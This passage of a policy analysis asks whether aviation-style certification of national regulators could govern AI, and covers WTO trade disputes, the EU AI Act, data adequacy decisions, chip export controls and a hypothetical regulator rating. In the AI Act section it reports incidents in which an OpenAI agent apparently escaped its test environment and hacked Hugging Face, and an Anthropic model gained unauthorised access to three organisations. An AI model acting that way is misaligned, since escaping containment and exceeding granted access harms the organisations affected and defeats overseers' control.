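The table also shows where the aviation analogy is inaccurate. Lewis Ho, one of the twelve, earlier co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which suggests restricting AI imports from uncertified countries and compares this to states closing their airspace to flights from places without "ICAO-certification". ICAO issues no such certificate, so the IAIO would have a power that ICAO has never had.

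A single certifier would spare countries from preparing for several examiners. It could also prevent contradictions like the one over Suriname, which the FAA listed in Category 1 shortly before the Commission banned all Surinamese airlines. And it might address the concern of the African Airlines Association, which wanted ICAO to publish any list of unsafe airlines because it considered ICAO impartial.

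But a mistake by a single certifier would open every market at once. Trager and colleagues mention that Kyrgyzstan resolved a significant safety concern after an ICAO audit in 2016, with help from Georgian, Turkish, Ukrainian and American experts. The European Commission kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines for roughly another decade. A single certifier that was satisfied once Kyrgyzstan had resolved that concern would have let the airlines back into Europe much sooner.

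The proposal partly allows for this by letting countries run their own assessments beside the IAIO's, as the FAA does beside ICAO's. A leading state might do so if it knew of a danger it did not want to explain to others. But the more often a certified country failed these national assessments, the less its certificate would be worth. Another option is a club of aligned countries that sets its own standards. It could start faster and share secrets more easily, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its rules as legitimate.

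Trager and colleagues support the analogy with two figures. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in passenger numbers, and the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The fall in accidents is weak evidence about the effect of certifying states, because the FAA began its programme only in 1992 and ICAO began its audits in 1999. The FATF figure measures compliance with rules, and Trager and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

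The proposal set an ambitious timetable, in which a global summit would start the process and governments would agree on the regime's structure within six months. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. However, the most powerful countries broadly agreed about what they wanted from aviation, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these countries don't agree about AI.

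### Replies and alternatives since 2023

The closest reply to the IAIO proposal is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and calls the IAIO the most similar substantive proposal to its own. The IAIO would certify countries, whereas this agency would monitor individual companies and computing clusters, possibly with its own inspectors. The paper also points out that the IAEA is backed by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while ICAO and FATF have no non-proliferation regime behind them.

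The better approach depends on how much harm a single project could do. A country with a good aviation regulator can still have one badly run airline, and most passengers will be fine. If one badly run data centre could cause a catastrophe, a certificate for the whole country would be too crude. But direct inspection would require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their leading AI companies, which Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid. They also considered the IAEA's enforcement route, through the UN Security Council, too slow and political.

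Speed is a problem for the IAIO as well. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Trager and colleagues answered that a private or partly private body could revise its standards faster than a UN agency. That would reduce only part of the delay, because national governments would still have to change their own rules, which Mexico was slow to do after ICAO's amendments.

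Other proposals would certify AI systems rather than governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending existing accreditation networks to AI, so that a certificate issued in one country would count in others. Companies with certified systems would get easier access to foreign markets and avoid repeating the same tests. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) also argues for independent certification and describes a law that Connecticut's governor signed in June 2026. The law creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations check whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives.

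Certifying systems is fairer to a careful company in a badly regulated country, because under the IAIO the company would fail along with its government. But it has the weakness that led the FAA to rate governments. A company can change its product soon after an inspection, and AI companies change theirs far more often than airlines change their fleets.

If an IAIO rated governments, it would need better evidence than is now publicly available. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index, grades oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in tiers from S down to D. Specific policy arrangements for agents are enough for tier B, while the two higher tiers also require regulatory action. A separate part of the index covers cross-border cooperation, including market-access arrangements. It relies on public searches, which can find a law but may not show whether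 anyone has applied it.

Membership of international forums is weaker evidence still, because joining a forum, like joining ICAO, does not show that a country's regulator works. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts sixteen of its twenty jurisdictions as Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process and fourteen as members of the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. Harack and Trager have since worked on verifying compliance, in a 2025 report that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites.

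### Why trade law matters more for AI than for airlines

A government that objects to an FAA rating has little chance of challenging it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because an annex to the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) excludes air traffic rights. The GATS has no such exclusion for AI. Selling access to a chatbot over the internet would probably count as a service under the GATS, while chips, robots and cars are goods under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Trager and colleagues note in an appendix on trade law that lawyers still debate whether these agreements apply to AI, but assume that they do.

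Both agreements generally forbid a member to treat one fellow member's products worse than another's. The trade lawyer Howse (2002) writes that offering different terms of access to different members will almost always count as discrimination. The IAIO's import bans would do this by design, so a country that imposed one would need an exception.

Both agreements have exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health, and for measures that protect public morals. The GATS exception on morals also covers public order. To qualify, a measure must fit one of these exceptions, and the government must not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises protectionism.

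The word "necessary" in the first test is demanding. According to the appendix, a WTO panel would consider:

1. how important the interest is that the measure protects
2. how much the measure contributes to protecting it
3. how much it restricts trade
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues thought that AI bans would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively and followed internationally agreed standards. The first point should be easy if the danger is to people's lives. The fourth is harder, because an exporting country could say that the importer should test each AI model instead. The importer could reply that testing a finished model doesn't show whether the company protects it from theft or will test the next version properly. Ramp inspections of aircraft have a similar limit.

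The agreements also have security exceptions, which Trager and colleagues cite in support of the plan. These exceptions would fit controls on chips with military uses better than a ban on cars with AI-designed brakes.

### Shrimp-Turtle: the United States certifies governments

The best precedent for the IAIO is a US law on shrimp imports. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, except from countries that the United States had certified. To be certified, a country usually had to make its trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets, and show that it enforced the rule. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO about the ban.

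A panel ruled that a government could not use the exceptions to make market access depend on another country's conservation policies. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this in 1998. It reasoned that such conditions may be common in measures covered by the exceptions, and that ruling them out in advance would make most of the exceptions useless. The judgment therefore gives the IAIO's central idea, access in return for better regulation, a basis in trade law.

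The Appellate Body also approved of the law's design. The ban was closely connected to saving turtles, and it exempted farmed shrimp, whose production does not harm them. American trawlers had to use the devices too. But the United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law:

- It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, without asking whether that suited their conditions.
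- It refused shrimp caught with the approved devices if they came from an uncertified country's waters.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to introduce the devices, and the rest had four months. India alone estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.
- It gave countries no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. A country that failed could find out only by noticing that it was missing from the published list.

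The ruling angered environmentalists, and hundreds of people marched through Seattle in turtle costumes during the WTO's meeting there in November 1999 (Musto and Redgwell, *United States—Shrimp*, 2017). But the United States did not have to give up its ban. It revised the guidelines, and when Malaysia challenged it again after the deadline to comply passed in December 1999 (WTO Appellate Body, 2001), the United States won.

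Howse explains that, under the second ruling, the United States could insist on a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, as long as it accepted different ways of achieving that. It had to make a comparable effort to negotiate with all the countries affected, but it did not have to reach a treaty, since that requirement would have let any of them block the ban by refusing to sign.

By then the United States was also accepting individual shipments of shrimp caught with the devices, even from uncertified countries. The panel in the second case thought that trade law required this. Howse disagrees, because the Appellate Body had accepted in principle that access may depend on a government's policies. The question matters for AI because the equivalent would be admitting a carefully developed model from an uncertified country, much as the EU exempts some airlines from country-wide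 bans.

The case also drew criticism, which an AI scheme would face again. Howse quotes the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who accused the judges of bowing to environmental groups from rich countries and making law at the expense of poorer ones. Others feared that governments could restrict almost any trade once they could judge one another's policies. Howse answers that the treaty's text contains no rule against such conditions, and that the judges had no authority to add one.

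An AI ban would face a stricter test than the shrimp ban did. The United States relied on a GATT exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, so it only had to show that the shrimp ban was a measure "relating to" conservation, not that it was necessary. AI is not a natural resource, and the GATS has no equivalent exception.

### US-Gambling: a ban on an online service

Antigua and Barbuda's dispute with the United States shows how the necessity test works for services sold over the internet. Antiguan companies wanted to offer online gambling to Americans, but three federal laws prohibited it. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body ruled that the United States had promised foreign suppliers full access to its market for gambling services, and that a complete ban therefore amounted to a "zero quota".

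A country that has promised access for the relevant online services could likewise break its promise by banning foreign AI. Governments wrote many of these promises in the 1990s, before anyone sold today's AI models, so lawyers would probably first argue over whether the old categories cover AI.

The United States defended its ban under the exception for public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud, and compulsive and underage gambling. The Appellate Body rejected a panel's finding that the ban could not be necessary because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua first. It reasoned that the outcome of talks is uncertain, so judges cannot compare them with a ban as an alternative. The United States also did not have to rule out every possible alternative. Antigua had to propose one, and the United States would then have had to show why it was not reasonably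 available.

This ruling makes an AI ban easier to defend. A government could reject an alternative that was merely theoretical, too expensive or unable to provide the level of protection it had chosen. The WTO Appellate Body also accepted, without asking for a statistical study, that a complete ban on remote gambling was bound to contribute to reducing the problems that remote gambling causes. That helps the IAIO, because even the aviation programmes have no good statistical study after more than twenty years.

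The WTO Appellate Body found the three laws necessary, but the United States lost again on the second test. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The Appellate Body found that the United States had not shown that its prohibitions applied to foreign and domestic companies alike. An AI ban could fail in the same way if the importing country exempted its own companies from a test it required of foreign ones.

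### What a lawful AI scheme would need

The two disputes suggest how a government could design a ban to survive a challenge. The government would have to hold its own AI companies to the same standards and accept foreign rules that worked differently but were equally effective. If it offered some countries technical help and three years to adapt, it should offer the same to others in a similar position. The IAIO or the importing government would need to give a country a hearing before refusing it a certificate, and written reasons and some form of appeal afterwards.

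The EU Air Safety List already comes close to this procedure. An AI programme that copied the FAA's short announcements would be harder to defend, although the FAA's discussions with foreign regulators make its process better than the original shrimp certification process.

An international standard would also help, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on one. Trager and colleagues hoped that the IAIO could supply such standards. But the agreement covers only goods, so it would do little in a dispute over an online chatbot. It also defines an international body as one open to all WTO members, so a closed club of allies would not qualify.

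The ban on goods made with uncertified AI looks especially vulnerable because in many cases it would restrict a great deal of trade for little safety. If a furniture company used an uncertified chatbot to write its assembly instructions, refusing the chairs would protect hardly anyone. The shrimp law survived the first test partly because it left out shrimp whose harvest posed no danger to turtles. A narrower AI ban, covering the models themselves and perhaps products whose safety depends on them, would have a better chance.

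The other weak point is the strong version of enforcement, the rule that makes the IAIO hardest to evade. A country could regulate its own AI perfectly and still lose its certificate for refusing to ban AI from somewhere else. Its products would be as safe as before, so a panel might conclude that the ban on them was meant to coerce its government. The certified countries could answer that uncertified AI might reach them through that country, but asking for records of where a product's AI came from would be a less harsh way to deal with that risk.

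### How far WTO rulings can be enforced

The WTO can't force a government to open its market. If the losing side does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by restricting trade. Antigua won its case in 2005, but the dispute continued through a compliance panel, an arbitration over retaliation and the withdrawal of trade concessions (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). The United States moved to withdraw its promise on gambling instead of opening the market. In 2007 the arbitrator capped Antigua's retaliation at $21 million a year, a trivial amount relative to the American economy.

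Enforcement has since weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had rejected its argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

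The EU, China and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A Chinese complaint against an EU ban on its AI could therefore still end in a binding decision, while the United States could indefinitely block a binding decision against its own ban. This gives the United States more freedom than the EU to run a scheme that breaks WTO rules. But the countries it shut out could ban American AI in response, and might do so without waiting for the WTO's permission.

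## Rules that already restrict access to AI markets and chips

No rule in force appears to make market access depend on how well a foreign state oversees the safety of its AI companies, though the proposed International AI Organization would assess this. Under the EU AI Act, officials examine companies and their AI products, wherever the companies are based. The EU also assesses how well foreign governments protect privacy before it lets personal data move freely to their countries. The United States decides who may buy advanced chips mainly on national security grounds, and several governments have restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek because of worries about data.

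| Rule | Whom officials judge | On what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A company and its AI models or systems | Safety, documentation and transparency |
| EU adequacy decisions | A foreign state's legal system | Protection of personal data |
| US chip export controls | The buyer and the country it belongs to | National security |
| Restrictions on DeepSeek | One company's service, and sometimes Chinese law | Privacy and data security |

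### How the AI Act treats foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers a foreign company whose system runs abroad if people use the output in the EU. Parliament and member states amended the Act in 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

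A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. Its provider must write a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The provider must also keep technical documents for regulators and give other companies the information they need to build products on the model. Providers that release a model openly are exempt from the last two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

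The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten times the illustrative licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023. The provider has two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has passed this threshold, though it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

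A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A provider that appoints nobody risks losing access to the market (Friedl, 2025).

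A representative makes it easier to enforce the rules against a company with no European office, but it does not involve the company's home government. An American company has the same duties under the Act as a company from a country with no AI law. The Act gives the American company no exemption even if its home regulator has already inspected its models thoroughly.

The EU is also less strict about market entry for AI than for aviation. A foreign airline needs a permit from EASA before its first commercial flight, but a company can launch a general-purpose model without prior approval. The Act does require "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be assessed before they go on sale, but the assessment again covers only the system and its maker.

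### The power to withdraw a model

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can take four main steps:

1. Ask the provider for documents and other information.
2. Evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and even its source code.
3. Request measures from the provider, from correcting its paperwork to restricting the model in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it.
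4. Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Airlines facing a European ban have similar rights to see the case against them and answer it.

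If the Commission removed one American company's model from the market, other American companies could keep selling theirs, even if the problem arose from a gap in American oversight that applied to them too. A country-wide airline ban, by contrast, shuts out every airline the failing regulator oversees.

The Commission used the first of these powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, describes supervision before that month as very cooperative. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on news agency accounts, reports that more than 30 providers received a request, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

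On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by warning that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. OpenAI and Anthropic received these requests after two incidents that summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

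Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may protect a company whose unreleased model escaped during a test. But it also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that stem from a model's development. If the exclusion applies, the EU could withdraw a dangerous product but would have little say over how a foreign company tests the next one, which a domestic regulator would supervise.

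### The timetable in late 2026

The original Act would have applied most of its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Providers of those models can use a code of practice instead.

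The EU responded by postponing the rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
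| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines, and most transparency rules start |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added in 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |

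The rules and penalties for the most powerful models are already in force, but by early December 2026 the Commission had been enforcing them for only four months. It is too soon to say whether the threat of losing the European market changes how foreign companies work.

### Adequacy decisions: the EU judges foreign privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to the aviation method. It restricts sending personal data out of the EU, but the Commission can lift most of those restrictions for a country by deciding that its data protection is adequate. A Spanish retailer can store customers' addresses on a Japanese company's server without special safeguards because Japan has an adequacy decision.

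Article 45 of the GDPR tells the Commission what to examine:

- the country's laws and how it applies them, including its respect for human rights, the limits on government access to data, and whether people can go to court
- whether an independent data protection authority exists, works effectively and has enough power to enforce the rules
- the country's international commitments on privacy

The second point closely resembles what an aviation assessor checks. A country with a good privacy law but a powerless regulator should fail. But a country does not have to copy the GDPR to pass. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that its protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which allows different methods, as does the "comparable in effectiveness" test in the second shrimp ruling at the World Trade Organization.

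The Commission drafts the decision and asks the EU's board of data protection authorities for an opinion. A committee of member states then votes on it. Afterwards, the Commission has to monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. It can suspend or repeal the decision if data protection there gets worse. The FAA has no fixed interval for reassessing a foreign regulator. The Commission rarely withdraws approval. It finished reviewing eleven older decisions in January 2024 and kept them all.

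A company in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data if it signs standard contracts that bind it to protect the data, provided that local law lets it keep those promises. This gives a careful company a way around its government's poor rating, which the FAA does not allow airlines. It also weakens the pressure on the government, since trade can continue without reform.

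### How the EU court struck down two arrangements with the United States

The Commission approved the first American arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2000. Companies joined by promising to follow a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to a country where intelligence agencies could read it.

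The Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid on 6 October 2015. The principles gave way to national security requirements and bound only the companies, not the American government. The Commission had in effect approved the companies without establishing that American law limited surveillance enough or gave Europeans a way to challenge it.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, the next year. This time the American government gave written assurances about surveillance and appointed an ombudsperson to handle European complaints. Schrems's case returned to the Court, which struck down Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020. It held that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. The ruling took effect at once, although more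 than 5,000 companies were using the arrangement. Many of them switched to standard contracts, but in May 2023 the Irish authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data under such contracts.

In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a review court for complaints. The Commission approved the resulting Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged that decision too. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the next month.

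This history is good evidence that a large market can get even the most powerful state to change its rules on a sensitive subject. The United States set up the new complaints system because data transfers were under threat. But the change was limited, because Congress did not rewrite the surveillance law and a later president can revoke an executive order. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of an oversight board that the Commission had relied on in its decision, which left it unable to take formal decisions.

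It also shows how hard it is for officials to fail an important trading partner. The Commission twice approved the United States on terms that the Court found inadequate, and this came to light only because a private citizen complained. Both aviation programmes let a failing country argue its case, but neither gives outsiders a comparable way to contest a pass. An AI scheme would probably need one, since the countries with the largest AI industries would also be the hardest to reject.

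### American chip rules and the abandoned country tiers

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies such as Nvidia design most of them. The US government can therefore influence who builds AI by requiring a licence to export the chips. It first imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. A year later it extended them to more than 40 other countries, mostly to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries. It also applied them to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies operate.

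In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department published a much wider scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted the world into what people soon called three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have a limit on how much computing power they could import through 2027.
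- Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would remain largely shut out.

The limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for AI, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

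1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A country could import up to roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and companies that met strict security requirements could apply to exceed it.

These tiers resemble the FAA's categories because a company's access depended partly on its country. A government could also double its country's limit by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States, according to the White House's summary. But officials based the tiers on whether chips would reach China and whether a country was a reliable partner, so a middle-tier country could not have moved up by hiring inspectors to check whether its AI companies tested their models properly.

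The tiers never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The older controls stayed in place.

The Trump administration then made deals with individual countries and buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. Individual deals are more flexible than a system of tiers, but another government can't easily tell what it would have to do to get the same terms.

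In January 2026 the department also relaxed its policy on China. It now considers licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Among other conditions, the exporter must show that the sale will not cause a shortage in the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures to screen its customers. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the amount sold in the United States.

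None of these conditions depends on how China supervises its AI developers. Chinese companies would need a licence for the same chips even if China had the strictest AI regulator in the world.

The US government can also apply export controls to finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and customers did not regain access until July. Cornelißen cites the episode as a reason for European businesses to plan for suddenly losing a model. Either a US or an EU decision could cause such a loss.

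### Restrictions on DeepSeek and their stated grounds

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot in January 2025 that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Governments began restricting it within weeks. Their measures fall into two groups.

Privacy regulators acted against the service itself. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025, after the company claimed in reply to its questions that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February on the advice of the privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The app returned to South Korean app stores in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Like an airline that gets off the EU list, the company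 knew what was wrong and could regain access by correcting it.

Other governments banned DeepSeek only from official devices. Taiwan and Australia did so by early February 2025, citing security risks, and several American states adopted similar rules. The Czech government followed in July, when its cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese law can oblige companies to cooperate with the state, including by handing over data. This objection, unlike Italy's, is to China's legal system, so DeepSeek can't resolve it by rewriting its privacy policy. But the agency worried that the Chinese state has too much control over the company's data, not that it supervises AI safety too weakly.

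In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner applied the privacy rules to an AI service. She reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google, asking them to consider removing the app from their German stores. China has no adequacy decision, and she found that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had equivalent protection there. So, at least for privacy, the quality of a foreign state's law can already affect whether an AI service reaches the European market. An American chatbot company that has joined the Data Privacy Framework does not have to show that the United States gives users' data equivalent protection.

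### The provisions closest to an oversight test

Three provisions of the AI Act take some account of foreign institutions. One exempts foreign police and courts that use AI while cooperating with the EU, but only if their country adequately protects fundamental rights. The exemption depends on a judgement about how a state protects rights, and it determines whether the Act applies to those authorities, not whether a company may sell its products.

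Article 39 lets testing bodies in another country certify high-risk systems for the EU market if the EU has an agreement with that country. A body must meet the EU's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This could save a foreign company a second round of tests in Europe. However, EU officials would rely on the testing body's competence, and the country's regulator could still supervise AI companies poorly after certification.

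Finally, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. Under such an agreement, a foreign regulator that found a company had hidden a serious fault in a model could send the evidence to the AI Office, which could then request the company's records. Neither side would have to accept the other's verdict, and the AI Office would learn something about how well the foreign regulator works.

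## Could the aviation method work for AI?

No government yet rates foreign AI regulators, so a test of the aviation method has to use a hypothetical assessment. The method would probably work best on countries whose companies sell AI services over the internet and need customers in a larger market. It would do little about models that anyone can download. It would have the least power over the United States and China, which build most of the leading models.

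### Rating an invented regulator

Suppose an invented country, Arvenia, has two AI companies, one of which trains an advanced model and sells access to it abroad. Assessors from a larger market spend a week with Arvenia's AI regulator. They read its files and visit one company, but only to see how the regulator supervises it. The table adapts ICAO's eight critical elements into illustrative duties for an AI regulator and gives the assessors' hypothetical findings.

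| Element | Duty of an AI regulator | Finding in Arvenia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Have legal power to enter AI companies, test unreleased models and stop a release | The law grants all three powers | Meets |
| Regulations | Set rules on safety tests, protection against theft and incident reports | Complete and up to date | Meets |
| State system | Run an agency with secure funding, separate from the ministry that promotes AI | Separate agency with a five-year budget | Meets |
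| Qualified staff | Employ enough people who can test a model and judge a company's security | 9 of 30 technical posts filled | Fails |
| Guidance and tools | Use common test methods and secure computers to run them | Uses tests that foreign AI institutes publish | Meets |
| Licensing | Make companies prove that they meet the rules before they release an advanced model | Checked the one advanced model before release | Meets |
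| Surveillance | Keep inspecting, including new versions and models that only staff use | No inspection since the release | Fails |
| Resolution | Set deadlines, check repairs, and fine companies or withdraw models | A known security fault open for 14 months, with no penalty | Fails |

Arvenia meets four of the five elements for setting up an oversight system but only one of the three for putting it into practice. The FAA requires a country to meet all eight, so it would fail an aviation authority with this record. The regulator can't hire enough experts, so nobody inspects the company after the release or follows up on the open fault.

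Real countries show a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the index of countries' AI oversight, covers 24 countries and treats the top two of its five tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries reached those two tiers for writing and updating standards, but only six did for incident reporting and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. If passing required a top-two tier in all three areas, at most five of the 24 countries could pass.

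An assessment focused on the most advanced models might be harsher still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions it examined outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

Two-thirds of aviation authorities fell short in the FAA's early results, and the failure rate would probably be higher in a first round of AI ratings. If nearly every country failed, the ratings would do little to help buyers choose between them, and penalising them all would cut the assessing market off from most foreign AI. The assessors would need a transition period, or a middle grade for countries that are improving.

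The index does not count adopting a law as carrying it out, and this rule would be useful in such an assessment. Its researchers looked for records of enforcement, emergency exercises and responses to incidents, but they acknowledged that finding no public evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing. An FAA-style visit could settle many of those cases, because the assessors could ask for records that are not public.

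Those files will contain little if companies hide their accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act by borrowing two principles from aviation: separating reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate. An assessor could therefore ask whether an Arvenian engineer can report a near miss without prosecutors using the report against her employer.

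### Warning, freeze or ban

A published warning is the mildest penalty for a failing country, because it disrupts the market very little and leaves customers to decide whether to act on it. Warnings might work better for AI than for airlines, since few passengers look up their airline, while a bank choosing an AI supplier has lawyers and security staff to check a list. People using a free chatbot would probably behave more like passengers.

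The larger market could freeze either the Arvenian company's customer base or its models. Under a customer freeze, the company could keep serving its existing business customers but not sign new ones, much as an airline in Category 2 keeps its existing flights. Under a model freeze, it could keep selling its current model but not launch a better one. A model freeze would hurt sooner than a cap on flights, because a five-year-old AI model, unlike a jet of the same age, can't compete with a new one.

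A freeze on a company's models would have to allow security repairs, because customers need them. The company would then have a reason to describe every improvement as a repair, and somebody would have to check its claims. A freeze on new customers avoids most of this problem and is probably the better first penalty.

A full ban puts the most pressure on Arvenia but also harms its customers. When an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A sudden import ban could do the same to a hospital that had built its records system on an Arvenian model. Except in an emergency, a country imposing a ban would need to give customers several months' notice so they could switch.

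### When compliance pays

A simple calculation shows how the size of the market, the penalty and the quality of inspection work together. All the figures are invented. Arvenia's AI companies earn $5 billion a year, and proper oversight would cost the country $200 million a year. A warning loses the companies 2 per cent of their sales in the penalising market, a freeze 20 per cent and a ban all of them. The government complies if the expected loss is larger than the cost of oversight:

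expected loss = total AI revenue × market's share of it × share of those sales lost × chance of detection

For a freeze by a market that provides 30 per cent of the revenue, with a 50 per cent chance each year that assessors detect poor oversight and impose the penalty:

$5,000 million × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = $150 million

That is less than $200 million, so Arvenia keeps its weak regulator. The outcome changes with the other figures:

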